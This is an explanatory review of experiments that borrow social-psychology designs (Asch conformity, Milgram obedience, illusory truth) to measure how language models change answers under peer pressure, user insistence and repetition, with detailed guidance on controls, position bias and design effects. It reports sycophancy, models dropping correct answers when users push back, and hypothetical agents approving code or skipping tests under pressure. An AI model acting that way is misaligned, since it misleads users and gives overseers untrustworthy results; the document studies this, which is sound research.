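# Social-influence experiments on language models: repetition, consensus, credibility, motive and persuasion

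## Treating a language model as an experimental subject

Social-influence experiments on language models are controlled studies of how a model's answers and actions change when someone else appears to hold an opinion, repeat a claim or make a request. Large language models are the text-generating programs behind chat assistants. The experiments borrow their designs from social psychology, the study of how people affect one another's judgments and behaviour. A researcher might tell a model that five colleagues all gave the same wrong answer to an easy question, then check whether the model gives it too.

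The outcome matters in practice because models increasingly work as agents, carrying out a series of actions on someone's behalf. Bose (2026) points out in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* that they now do this in groups and while processing text that others wrote to persuade. An agent that drops a correct answer because four other agents disagree can pass the error on to whatever comes next. The outcome also matters scientifically, according to Bose, because models are odd test subjects whose training text includes descriptions of the classic experiments and their results.

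### Origins

The practice grew out of cognitive psychology. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve short written problems from the psychology literature. It solved six, and a person might plausibly have given any of its twelve answers. They then made small changes to the problems. One problem shows four cards, marked A, K, 4 and 7, and asks which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel on one side means an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, but when Binz and Schulz reordered the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. They decided that they could not conclude much from famous written problems alone, partly because GPT-3 had probably been trained on them, and moved on to tasks that a computer program generated anew for each trial.

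Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) named the wider programme in *Machine Psychology*, proposing to study models through the relation between input and output, much as psychologists study people without examining their brains. The approach suits commercial models whose internal workings outsiders cannot inspect. However, tests designed for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for a machine. *The Personality Illusion*, a 2025 paper on self-reports and behaviour in models, lists cultural context and the absence of lived experience among the problems.

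Most of the early work measured models' existing personality, values or political views. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, called this the static side of psychology. They studied the dynamic side, asking whether something a model reads can change its ratings, as it would change a person's. They knew of no earlier test of this. One of their two studies tested the effect of repeated statements, and the other the effect of news articles with a populist slant. They were interested in people and hoped that models could stand in for human volunteers, as mice do in drug research. Bose, three years later, is interested in the model itself.

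### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given some text, called the prompt or context, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Griffin and colleagues, after the words "John took his hat and", GPT-3 gave "left" a probability of 31%, "went" 19%, "coat" 13% and "put" 12%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

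A setting called temperature governs the picking. The model first assigns each candidate token i a raw score, z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all candidate tokens. At T = 1 the probabilities are the model's own, so "left" is about 1.6 times as likely as "went". Halving the temperature squares that ratio, to about 2.7. Doubling it takes the square root, about 1.3. As T approaches zero the most probable token wins every time.

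An answer is one draw from a distribution, so it is weak evidence of what the distribution looks like. If a social cue raises the probability of a wrong answer from 5% to 40%, the model still gives the right answer on every run at temperature 0, and the experimenter sees no effect. If a cue raises the probability from 49% to 51%, the answer at temperature 0 changes from right to wrong on every run, and a tiny shift looks like a large one. Sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature lets the experimenter estimate the size of the shift in both cases.

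Researchers do not agree on the best temperature setting. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend temperature 0 or a fixed seed (a number that makes the random draws repeatable) when a study must be exactly reproducible. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) recommends the default temperature with a fixed seed, because human participants vary too. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from models, suggests many runs at the default temperature where the budget allows, and warns that even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers from commercially hosted models. The choice can matter a good deal. In one of the two demonstrations in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 1.5 lowered Mistral Large's consistency across repeated runs from 0.911 to 0.611. Some models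 do not allow a choice. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.5 for every model, but two of OpenAI's reasoning models accepted only their default of 1.0.

Most prompts begin with a system prompt, a block of text that sets out the model's role and rules, usually written by the company or researcher who deploys it. The user's messages and the model's replies follow. Before each new reply, the software feeds the whole conversation so far back to the model. Without an added memory feature, nothing else carries over between replies or from earlier conversations, so every social cue in an experiment has to be somewhere in the context.

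How the model responds to that context depends on its training, which usually has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a body of text. For GPT-3 this was roughly 500 billion words, which Griffin and colleagues equate to ten thousand years of fast speech. A model with only this training continues a document the way similar documents usually do. In preference training, which comes later, people or another model used in their place compare candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. This helps turn a text predictor into an assistant, and it may also favour agreeable answers if the raters like them.

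In a "reasoning" mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Hagendorff and colleagues describe an early version that only required adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt; developers now train models to do this at length. The final answer then depends on these steps as well as on the prompt. While writing them, the model may check a majority's claim or produce arguments that lead it to accept the claim. It is therefore best to treat the same model with reasoning on and off as two subjects.

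### From the laboratory to the prompt

In an experiment, the researcher changes one thing and compares the outcome with a control condition without that change. The researcher assigns subjects to conditions at random so that the groups do not differ systematically in other ways. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the study that most conformity research on models adapts. Seven to nine college students sat in a room and said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one were confederates, people secretly working for the experimenter. The confederates unanimously named a wrong line on 12 of the 18 trials, or rounds of judging. People who match such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, so frequent errors in the group condition are evidence of the group's influence.

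For a model that reads only text, the lines become stated lengths and the confederates become sentences. A mock version of one trial could read as follows:

> This is a group task in visual judgment. The standard line is 15 units long. Line A is 12 units long, line B is 15 and line C is 18. Participants answer in order, and everyone can see the earlier answers. Participant 1 chose C. Participant 2 chose C. Participant 3 chose C. Participant 4 chose C. Participant 5 chose C. You are participant 6. Reply with one letter.

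The opening sentence would normally go in the system prompt. The control prompt leaves out the five answers or has the five participants choose B. The outcome is how often the model replies C. Bose uses this arrangement, with five scripted confederates who write into a shared transcript before the model answers. Scripting keeps the peers identical from run to run, which they would not be if other models played them live.

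Even this simple prompt has a confound, because the letter C appears far more often in the treatment than in the control. Hagendorff and colleagues warn that models can favour whichever label is most frequent among the examples in a prompt, so a reply of C might reflect either the peers' opinion or the letter's frequency. They also advise researchers to write a varied set of prompts rather than rely on a single wording, because slight changes can alter the output substantially.

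Of the terms borrowed from human experiments, "participant" fits language models worst. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* uses 30 "LLM-participants" for each model and condition, which differ only in the seed that sets which items each one is given and in what order. Griffin and colleagues simulated 1,000 participants for about $200 by giving one network, GPT-3, 1,000 different sets of prompts. Another thousand would have given the researchers more information about GPT-3 with those materials, but none about any other model. Bose similarly notes that the 41,904 model calls in that study's released data cluster by task and item, so they do not count as independent samples.

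Random assignment also has a different purpose with models. In human studies it evens out differences between people, since someone who has seen a majority give the wrong answer can't then serve as a fresh control. A model can receive both versions of a prompt in separate conversations with no carry-over, so there are no such differences to even out. Experimenters instead need to randomize which statements appear with the cue, their order, and which letter marks the right answer.

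The lack of carry-over between prompts is a problem when an experiment depends on earlier exposure. Griffin and colleagues wanted to show GPT-3 a statement and have it rate the statement's truth later, but two separate prompts would have had no link between them. They therefore opened the second prompt with a summary of the ratings from the first. The human volunteers had to rely on whatever they remembered of the earlier statements, while GPT-3 had them in its prompt. This difference between the two experiments would remain even if their results matched perfectly.

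### Persuasion, conformity, compliance and obedience

Social psychologists distinguish several kinds of influence that people treat as one in everyday speech. For example, a model might be reviewing a proposed software change.

Persuasion is a change in beliefs or attitudes caused by exposure to a communication. For example, a model that rated a code change risky might rate it safe after a programmer explains why it is safe. The rating is the outcome to measure.

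Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define conformity as changing one's behaviour to match the responses of others. For example, a model conforms if it approves a change because four other reviewers have approved it, without anyone arguing for the change or asking the model to approve it.

Compliance is saying yes to a request. For example, a programmer asks the model to skip the usual tests, and it skips them. The request can be implicit, as in a political advertisement that praises a candidate without asking for a vote, but Cialdini and Goldstein hold that the target always recognises being urged to respond in a certain way. Compliance does not require a change of mind, so the model might skip the tests and still describe the code change as risky.

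Obedience is doing what an authority commands. The textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority* distinguishes it from compliance, which is a response to a request rather than a command. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) ordered volunteers to give another man what they believed were electric shocks, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. He scored each volunteer by the highest shock he gave before refusing to continue. In the software example, a message from the head of engineering orders the model to approve the change.

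It is hard to tell social influence from ordinary instruction-following in a chat assistant, because developers train it to do what people ask. An assistant that summarises a document on request has complied, but this isn't evidence of social influence. Experiments on compliance and obedience need an action that the model would normally refuse or advise against, so that the social cue has some resistance to overcome.

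### Informational and normative influence

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two reasons why a person may go along with a group, and the field still uses their distinction. Informational influence is the influence to accept what others say "as evidence about reality", as when a traveller in an unfamiliar station follows the crowd towards the exit. Normative influence is the influence to conform to other people's positive expectations, by doing what will please them or at least not put them off. A dinner guest responds to normative influence when he praises a dish that he still dislikes.

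Social pressure and information usually arrive together, so Deutsch and Gerard tried to vary the pressure while keeping the information the same. They ran versions of Asch's task with 101 students. Some sat face to face with the confederates, while others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer, and saw what they took to be the other students' choices as lights on a panel. When students did not first write down their own judgment, those who sat face to face made an average of 7.08 errors by following the majority over two series of 18 judgments, against 5.92 for the anonymous students. The average rose to 12.47 among another set of anonymous students, who were told that the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Deutsch and Gerard argued that the prize gave students no better reason to trust the others' eyesight, and seven of these 15 students spontaneously mentioned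 a sense of obligation to the group. The errors that remained under anonymity are harder to classify, since many students had not realised that the others could not identify them.

The same strategy works with prompts. A researcher can change the peers' record of accuracy while keeping their number and tone fixed, or keep the record fixed and change whether the peers will see the model's reply. The difficulty of the question matters too. A model that follows five peers on the date of an obscure battle may be using evidence sensibly, because five people who agree are often right. In the mock trial above, the prompt includes the lengths, so five votes for C give the model almost no reason to think that 18 equals 15.

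## What counts as a measured influence effect

An influence effect is the change in a model's answers or actions that a social cue causes. To measure it, a researcher runs one prompt with the cue and a matched control, which has the same task, length and context but no cue, and subtracts one result from the other:

influence effect = P(pushed answer | cue) − P(pushed answer | matched control)

P is a probability, and the pushed answer is the one that the other people in the prompt favour. A model adopts the pushed answer if it endorses that answer in the end.

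Suppose a researcher asks a model a few hundred questions, then asks each one again under two conditions. In the first, a user insists on a particular answer before the model replies again, and the model gives that answer 17% of the time. In the second, the user applies no pressure. The model still changes 6% of its answers because each reply is randomly sampled, and it gives the answer pushed in the first condition 2% of the time. The influence effect is 17 − 2 = 15 percentage points.

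A raw rate of changed answers isn't an influence effect, because it includes answers that would have changed anyway and changes to answers nobody suggested. It therefore makes an erratic model look easy to influence.

The correction for answer changes that occur without pushback can be large. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations in which a model had already answered a question, with and without one line of user pushback, keeping every other byte the same. They collected about 760,000 replays from eleven commercial models. On long arithmetic problems, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time with no pushback.

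### Matching the control

Matching prompts is hard because one edit often changes several features. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calls this prompt confounding. One of its examples is comparing two cultures by prompting the model in Chinese for one and English for the other, so any difference might come from the language.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found a confound of this kind in SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing a user at the expense of accuracy. SycEval compares objections made before the model answers with objections made afterwards. Its developers reported that models caved more to early objections and attributed this to timing. But at the two mildest levels of pressure, only the early objection included an alternative answer. The late one just told the model it was wrong and asked if it was sure.

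Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer, and tested three small open models. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model and question format. With naming held constant, early objections had a smaller effect than late ones in three of five comparisons, the reverse of the published result. SycEval tested commercial models, so these results don't establish how timing affects those models, but they do show that the original comparison couldn't separate timing from naming.

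Adding a cue also makes a prompt longer. In a related test, Gupta and colleagues added a filler sentence ("I have been looking at this particular question again this evening") to one of their comparison prompts to match the length of an instruction in another.

The line-judging prompt described earlier needs a control that repeats the letter C as often as the treatment does. One option is to keep the five participants and the five Cs but have each C name the row where a participant sits.

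### Flips, deference and corrections

The same influence effect can be harmful in one model and harmless in another, depending on which answers the model abandons. A model flips when it adopts a wrong answer on an item it can solve alone, and defers when it adopts someone else's answer on an item it can't.

To separate the two, a researcher needs to know what the model can do without pressure. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 conversations about each reasoning problem, with a different style of pressure in each. For each conversation, they classified the problem using the model's opening answers in the other twelve, given before any pressure. A problem counted as solvable if at least 80% of those answers were correct and unsolvable if at most 20% were, and they left out the problems in between. This way, no reply was used both to classify a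 problem and to score the model on it.

If the model starts with a wrong answer and the user pushes the right one, adopting the user's answer is an improvement. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points, when a user expressed a contrary opinion. Haiku 4.5 did the reverse, by 16.5 points. A single rate of changed answers would not show this difference.

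### Outcome measures

The most direct way to estimate the probabilities in the formula is to run each prompt many times and count the answers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) did this with multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank questions in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They asked each question 100 times alone and 100 times with a list of invented participants who all chose the same word, then subtracted that word's share of the answers without the list from its share with the list.

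Taking more samples per question reduces the variance of the average score, but only to a limit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Taking two samples per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and taking four reduces it by half. More samples can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. In a similar true/false example, temperature 0 removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

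With some models, the researcher can read the probability of each answer token. This removes sampling noise and shows shifts too small to change the model's most likely answer. Research on source credibility uses these probabilities to compute source preference, the change in an answer's probability when the prompt attributes conflicting claims to named sources. But the method only works if the model answers in its first token, without reasoning first. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou couldn't use it because token probabilities weren't available for the commercial models they tested. The method also measures the answer the model would give immediately, which may differ from its answer in a full reply.

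Rating scales capture degrees of belief or liking, but models often lean towards one end of a scale whatever the question. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) separated this leaning from real differences by using statements with opposite meanings. Suppose a respondent rates both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" at 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average is one point above the midpoint, which indicates a leaning towards high numbers, but the two ratings are equal, so they give no sign of an anxious or a calm personality. Someone who worries a lot might answer 4 and 2.

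This kind of leaning accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation among 56 models on a personality questionnaire, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation among people. Five of the models gave the same number for every statement.

An influence experiment is less exposed to this problem than a personality test, because subtracting a control removes a constant leaning towards one answer. The subtraction doesn't remove a leaning that the cue itself changes. Huang and Zhang asked models both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent respondent's probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should sum to 1. Under pressure the models often shifted towards "no" overall, and in the most extreme case the sum fell by 26 points. An experiment on whether a claim seems true should therefore include both the claim and its negation.

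Ratings can also fail to reflect behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and moral views with their behaviour in other tasks, and found weak or negative correlations. For sexism and racism, the models that behaved worst tended to get the best test scores.

Free text is closer to ordinary use, but researchers have to decide whether each reply adopts the pushed answer. They usually have another model judge this, and that model can make mistakes. Yang and colleagues used two judge models from different companies and kept only the replies on which the judges agreed, which was at least 95.7% in every configuration. Three human annotators agreed with the judges' shared verdict on 118 of 120 test items.

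Gupta and colleagues compared their judge with four people using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.70 against the human majority, while pairs of people averaged 0.63. The judge was therefore about as good as a person, although people often disagreed about the labels. Judges may also favour models like themselves, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did not use judge models to rate replies by models from the same provider.

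Finally, a researcher can record actions, as Milgram did with the highest shock each volunteer gave. For an agent that reviews code, the outcome might be whether it approves a change without running the tests. Actions are the most relevant outcome if the concern is what agents do, and a researcher can check them in a log without a judge. The control needs the same tools, files and starting state as the treatment, since an early action can change everything that follows. Long tasks also cost more to run, so a researcher can compare fewer of them.

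The choice of measure can change which model looks most easily influenced. Huang and Zhang compared free replies, yes/no questions and lettered options using rank correlation, which is 1 when two formats rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. When the user asserted the opposite verdict, the correlations between formats averaged 0.78 to 0.93. When the user challenged the model without asserting a verdict, they were 0.30 to 0.63.

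### Position bias

Position bias is a change in a model's performance that depends on where an answer or document appears in the prompt rather than on its content. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it by placing the correct answer to every exam question under A, then under B, C and D, and comparing accuracy across the four versions. When models answered directly, without worked examples in the prompt, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Adding five worked examples increased Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points.

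Strong models can still have the problem in other languages. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, even with an instruction to think step by step. Li and colleagues found almost no bias in DeepSeek-V3.2 when it reasoned at length before answering.

A model with no view on a two-option question might still pick A 60% of the time. If the answer the cue favors is listed as A in the treatment and B in the control, the researcher finds an effect of 60 − 40 = 20 points even though the cue did nothing. Using the same option order in both conditions removes this error, as Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did by reusing the same 100 random orders with and without the group.

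Running each question in both orders is still worthwhile, because the cue might make the model rely more on position, and a single order would count that as influence. If the pushed answer is always in the position the model favours, the control rate may also be too high to leave much room for an increase. Averaging over both orders gives the undecided model a control rate of 50% whichever answer the user pushes. With four options, the researcher can rotate the answers through all four positions. The correction is incomplete when one order already gives 0% or 100%, because position bias can't move the rate any further in that order. Huang and Zhang raise the same limitation for their paired yes/no questions.

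### Repeated samples and the design effect

A researcher can learn little about how a model handles other questions from 50 answers to the same one, however well they measure its performance on that question. If the question is easy for the model, most of the 50 answers will be right, and the fiftieth will add almost nothing. Treating them as 50 independent trials makes the result look much more certain than it is.

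Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, which they usually credit to Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of samples per item and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) defines ρ as the share of total variance that lies between groups, here the items. ρ is 0 if the items behave alike and 1 if every sample of an item gives the same result.

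With 100 items, 50 samples per item and a within-item correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 5,000 answers therefore provide about as much information as 5,000 / 15.7 ≈ 318 independent trials. If 17% of the answers match the pushed answer, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Treating all 5,000 answers as independent would give a margin of about 1 point.

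Drawing more samples per item barely helps, because each item's contribution approaches 1/ρ independent trials as n grows. These 100 items can therefore never be equivalent to more than about 333 independent trials. Spreading the same 5,000 answers over 1,000 items, with five samples each, would be equivalent to about 2,270.

Measured values of ρ can be this high or higher. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), an analysis of which people models mention in their answers, ρ was 0.258, so 2,400 answers to 120 prompts carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports values between 0.50 and 0.93 for models that rated the same item ten times, which means the ten ratings carried as much information as between one and two independent ratings.

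This calculation applies to a rate in one condition. An influence effect is a difference between two conditions, which normally use the same items. An item that is hard in one condition is usually hard in the other, so much of the variation cancels. The researcher can compute the difference for each item and then the standard error across those differences. Miller recommends this procedure for comparing two models on the same questions, and it also works for comparing two prompts.

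Models count as clusters too if the conclusions are meant to apply to models in general. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, a test on 11 to 20 models that should have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

### Stable and predictable effects

An effect is stable if it holds across new wordings, new items, other models and later versions of the same model. A small margin of error doesn't establish this, because it only covers the conditions the researcher tested. It helps to specify whether the direction or the size should hold, since an effect can keep its direction while its size changes several-fold.

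*Talked Out of the Truth*, a 2026 study of models that handle both images and text, found a strict order among five kinds of pressure with its original wording. A bare statement of the wrong answer was the strongest, followed by appeals to authority. The order among the weaker kinds didn't hold when the wording was paraphrased.

One of Huang and Zhang's findings held up better. The models that yielded most when a user asserted the opposite verdict weren't generally those that yielded most when a user merely challenged their answer. In the main experiment, rank correlations within each kind of pressure exceeded those between the two kinds by 0.86. With 80 new items and every line paraphrased, the gap was 0.65.

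Results for one model may not apply to its successor. In the same experiment, a fairly confident contrary opinion had an effect of 2.9 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25.5 points on Claude Sonnet 5. A mild challenge had a larger effect on the older model (15.2 points) than on the newer one (4.0 points).

An effect is predictable if a rule fitted on some conditions forecasts the results in others. A close fit to the original data isn't enough. For instance, Yang and colleagues' logistic model of yielding summarises the conversations it was fitted on, but a forecast would have to be about new conversations.

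An effect can vary in size between sets of questions and still be predictable. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, the fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on unsettled items, where at least 4 of a model's 21 unpressured answers disagreed with the rest, than on settled items, where all 21 agreed. Suppose the effect is 45 points on unsettled items and 5 points on settled ones. If a fifth of the items are unsettled, the average effect is 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 5 = 13 points. If the same two effects hold in a new set with half the items of each kind, the average should be 25 points. A result near 25 would support the prediction, even though it is far from 13.

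### CoBRA and convergent measurement

Even a stable, predictable effect may be specific to one test rather than reflect a general tendency such as conformity. Researchers usually check this by measuring the tendency in more than one way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that convergent validity means that measures of the same thing correlate, and discriminant validity means that they correlate more with one another than with measures of other things.

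Liu, Shang and Jin (2025), in *CoBRA*, applied the convergent part of this idea to four biases, with two paradigms (standard experimental procedures) for each:

| Bias | Paradigms adapted as prompts |
|---|---|
| Authority effect | Milgram's obedience experiment; Stanford prison experiment |
| Bandwagon effect | Asch's line task; messages about other hotel guests reusing towels |
| Confirmation bias | The four-card problem; choosing articles on a disputed topic |
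| Framing effect | A disease outbreak in terms of lives saved or lost; buying insurance |

Each prompt ends with five options, scored from 4 for the most biased to 0 for the least. The index is the average of these scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each option. If those probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, from most to least biased, the index is 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.05 + 0 = 2.95. Liu and colleagues read the probabilities directly from open models and estimated them from ten samples per question for closed ones. They randomised the order and labels of the options to reduce position bias.

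Liu and colleagues wanted to give simulated people a chosen amount of bias, and an initial test suggested that describing a character wouldn't work. Economists should be less prone to framing than shopkeepers, but only one of four models, GPT-4o mini, produced a clear difference in that direction. The researchers therefore built adjustable controls. One adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They derived the vector from differences between the activations when prompts told the model to have the bias, told it not to, or gave no such instruction.

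The researchers then checked whether settings from the insurance test worked in the disease test. For ten simulated characters, settings that produced more bias in one test also tended to do so in the other, with average rank correlations of 0.965 and 0.998 for two versions of the control. The insurance results thus predicted the order of the disease results, a modest form of forecasting.

The correlations are weaker evidence of a shared tendency than they appear. The two framing tests use almost the same five answer options, so a control that only made the model favour "I strongly prefer the positively framed option" would raise both scores. The authority tests have more varied options, but in the Milgram prompts the model says whether it agrees with an expert's claim, while in the prison prompts it is in charge and says how strictly it would enforce its orders. Liu and colleagues adjusted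 one bias at a time and left interactions between biases to future work, so discriminant validity remains open.

The index also differs from an influence effect because it has no matched control. In the Asch version, the model reads that everyone else in the room agrees with a claim, such as that cryptocurrencies are a scam, and then rates its own agreement. A model that already agreed with the claim would get a high bandwagon score even if the group had no influence on it. Subtracting the rating the model gives without the group would turn the score into an influence effect.

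## Repetition and judged truth

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge a repeated statement truer than a new one, even though repetition adds no evidence. It is one of the simplest kinds of influence to test on a language model because the prompt contains no argument for the statement, no endorsement of it and no request to accept it. New statements serve as the control.

### The effect in people

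Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had college students rate their confidence that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. Few students would have known the answers. The statements included a true one, that lithium is the lightest metal, and a false one, that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). The students returned for two more sessions at two-week intervals, in which only some of the statements were repeated. Their ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false.

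Psychologists usually explain this by fluency, the ease with which a person processes information. A statement is easier to process the second time. Since ease and truth often go together in everyday life, people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth, even when the ease comes only from repetition. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite evidence that people also rate unrepeated statements as truer when the font is easy to read. According to referential theory, a newer explanation, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions. The two explanations are compatible, because stronger links would also make the statement easier to process.

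*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies and found that participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement scores higher than about 69% of new ones. A larger analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated a smaller difference of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak or negative results are missing from the literature.

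People rate a statement as truer the more often they have seen it, but each repetition adds less than the one before. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked for truth ratings a week later. The largest increase came from seeing a statement a second time.

Repetition makes false statements, such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal, seem truer to people, and knowing the right answer does little to prevent this. According to Ye and colleagues, rewarding accuracy doesn't remove the effect either. Making people think about truth when they first encounter a statement helps more, for example by having them rate its accuracy.

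### Mere exposure, new evidence and insistence

The mere exposure effect, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc described in 1968, is people's tendency to like something more after encountering it. In experiments on statements, the term covers a rise in ratings generally, including ratings of how important or interesting a statement seems. Repetition might therefore raise truth ratings only as part of a general rise. Most studies of illusory truth in people can't rule this out, because they collect only truth ratings.

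Repetition also differs from new evidence. If two witnesses independently report the same accident, the second report is a reason to be more confident, whereas reading the first report twice is not. The distinction is harder to maintain in an experiment, where a reader may assume that a claim is repeated because many people believe it.

A user who keeps repeating a false claim in conversation also puts pressure on the model to agree, which an anonymous statement in a list does not.

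Statements can also be repeated in a model's training data rather than in its prompt. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that repeated falsehoods in continued pretraining can overwrite a model's internal representations of facts. This changes the model itself, whereas repetition in a prompt affects only the current conversation. Griffin and colleagues considered training GPT-3 on their statements but thought this would be more like learning facts at school than like the standard experiment.

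### GPT-3

Griffin and colleagues wrote 100 statements, such as "Orchids grow wild in every continent", and gave them to 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants. They simulated the participants with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since retired. Each participant rated 32 statements and then a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. Participants rated each statement from 1 to 6 for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful it was).

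Rating a statement for interest, importance or sentiment raised the truth rating that people and GPT-3 later gave it. For a statement in the middle of the scale, the increase was 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for GPT-3. Ratings on those three scales did not rise comparably for either group, which counts against mere exposure as the explanation.

For both people and GPT-3, repetition no longer increased truth ratings when the first rating had also been for truth. GPT-3 could have matched people here simply by copying its earlier truth rating, which was still in its prompt. People and GPT-3 also started from quite different judgments. The average human truth rating for "Spiders have exactly six legs" was 2.0, while GPT-3 gave it 6.0, the maximum.

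### Five feeds and one recurring post

Researchers also use language models to simulate social network users, partly to study how misinformation spreads. For this to work, the simulated users should respond to repetition roughly as people do. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested whether they do, using the statements from the GPT-3 experiment.

Each model was told to act as a Twitter/X user and saw five news feeds of four posts each, one after another. One post appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 appeared once each. The model could reshare each post, comment on it or do nothing. Then, in the same conversation, it rated the recurring post and three new statements from 1 to 7.

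The researchers used each of the 100 statements in turn as the recurring post, with ten different sets of surrounding posts and three runs of each set. They did this with the four rating scales and four models, three of which they ran at two temperatures, for a total of 336,000 ratings.

The table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones, in points on the seven-point scale:

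| Scale | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised the truth ratings of both Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, but their ratings on other scales suggest different biases. Gemma's truth ratings rose more than its ratings on any other scale, so Bouleimen and colleagues classify its response as an illusory truth effect. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, which they consider more consistent with mere exposure. Repetition had no detectable effect on the truth ratings of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and slightly lowered its interest ratings. Meta's Llama rated repeated statements slightly truer but lower on every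 other scale.

These classifications are less certain than the individual numbers. Gemma's importance and sentiment ratings rose by well over half a point, so its response was partly a general rise in ratings, with an additional rise for truth. Qwen's truth ratings rose more than its interest or sentiment ratings. It would also be classified as showing illusory truth if not for the comparison with importance, a difference of 0.17 points.

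Importance is also a doubtful control here, because a claim that appears in five feeds in a row is apparently getting attention, which is a sensible reason to rate it as more important. The posts had no named authors, so a model might also assume that five different people made the claim. Qwen's pattern could then come from inferring that the claim was popular rather than from familiarity. Griffin and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem, because appearing earlier in a rating task is not evidence that a statement is popular.

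One result does support the classification of Gemma. Ten of the 100 statements are opinions, such as "Bob Dylan is not a good singer". Repeating these had no significant effect on Gemma's truth ratings but raised its sentiment ratings by 0.73 points. A tendency specific to factual claims would produce this pattern, although ten statements is a small sample. Qwen's truth ratings rose by 0.50 points even for opinions.

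The experiment also has no condition in which a model rates a post it has seen once. The new statements had not appeared before and the recurring one had appeared five times, so the results don't show how much the four appearances after the first mattered. In Hassan and Barber's human experiments, the first exposure raised judged truth the most.

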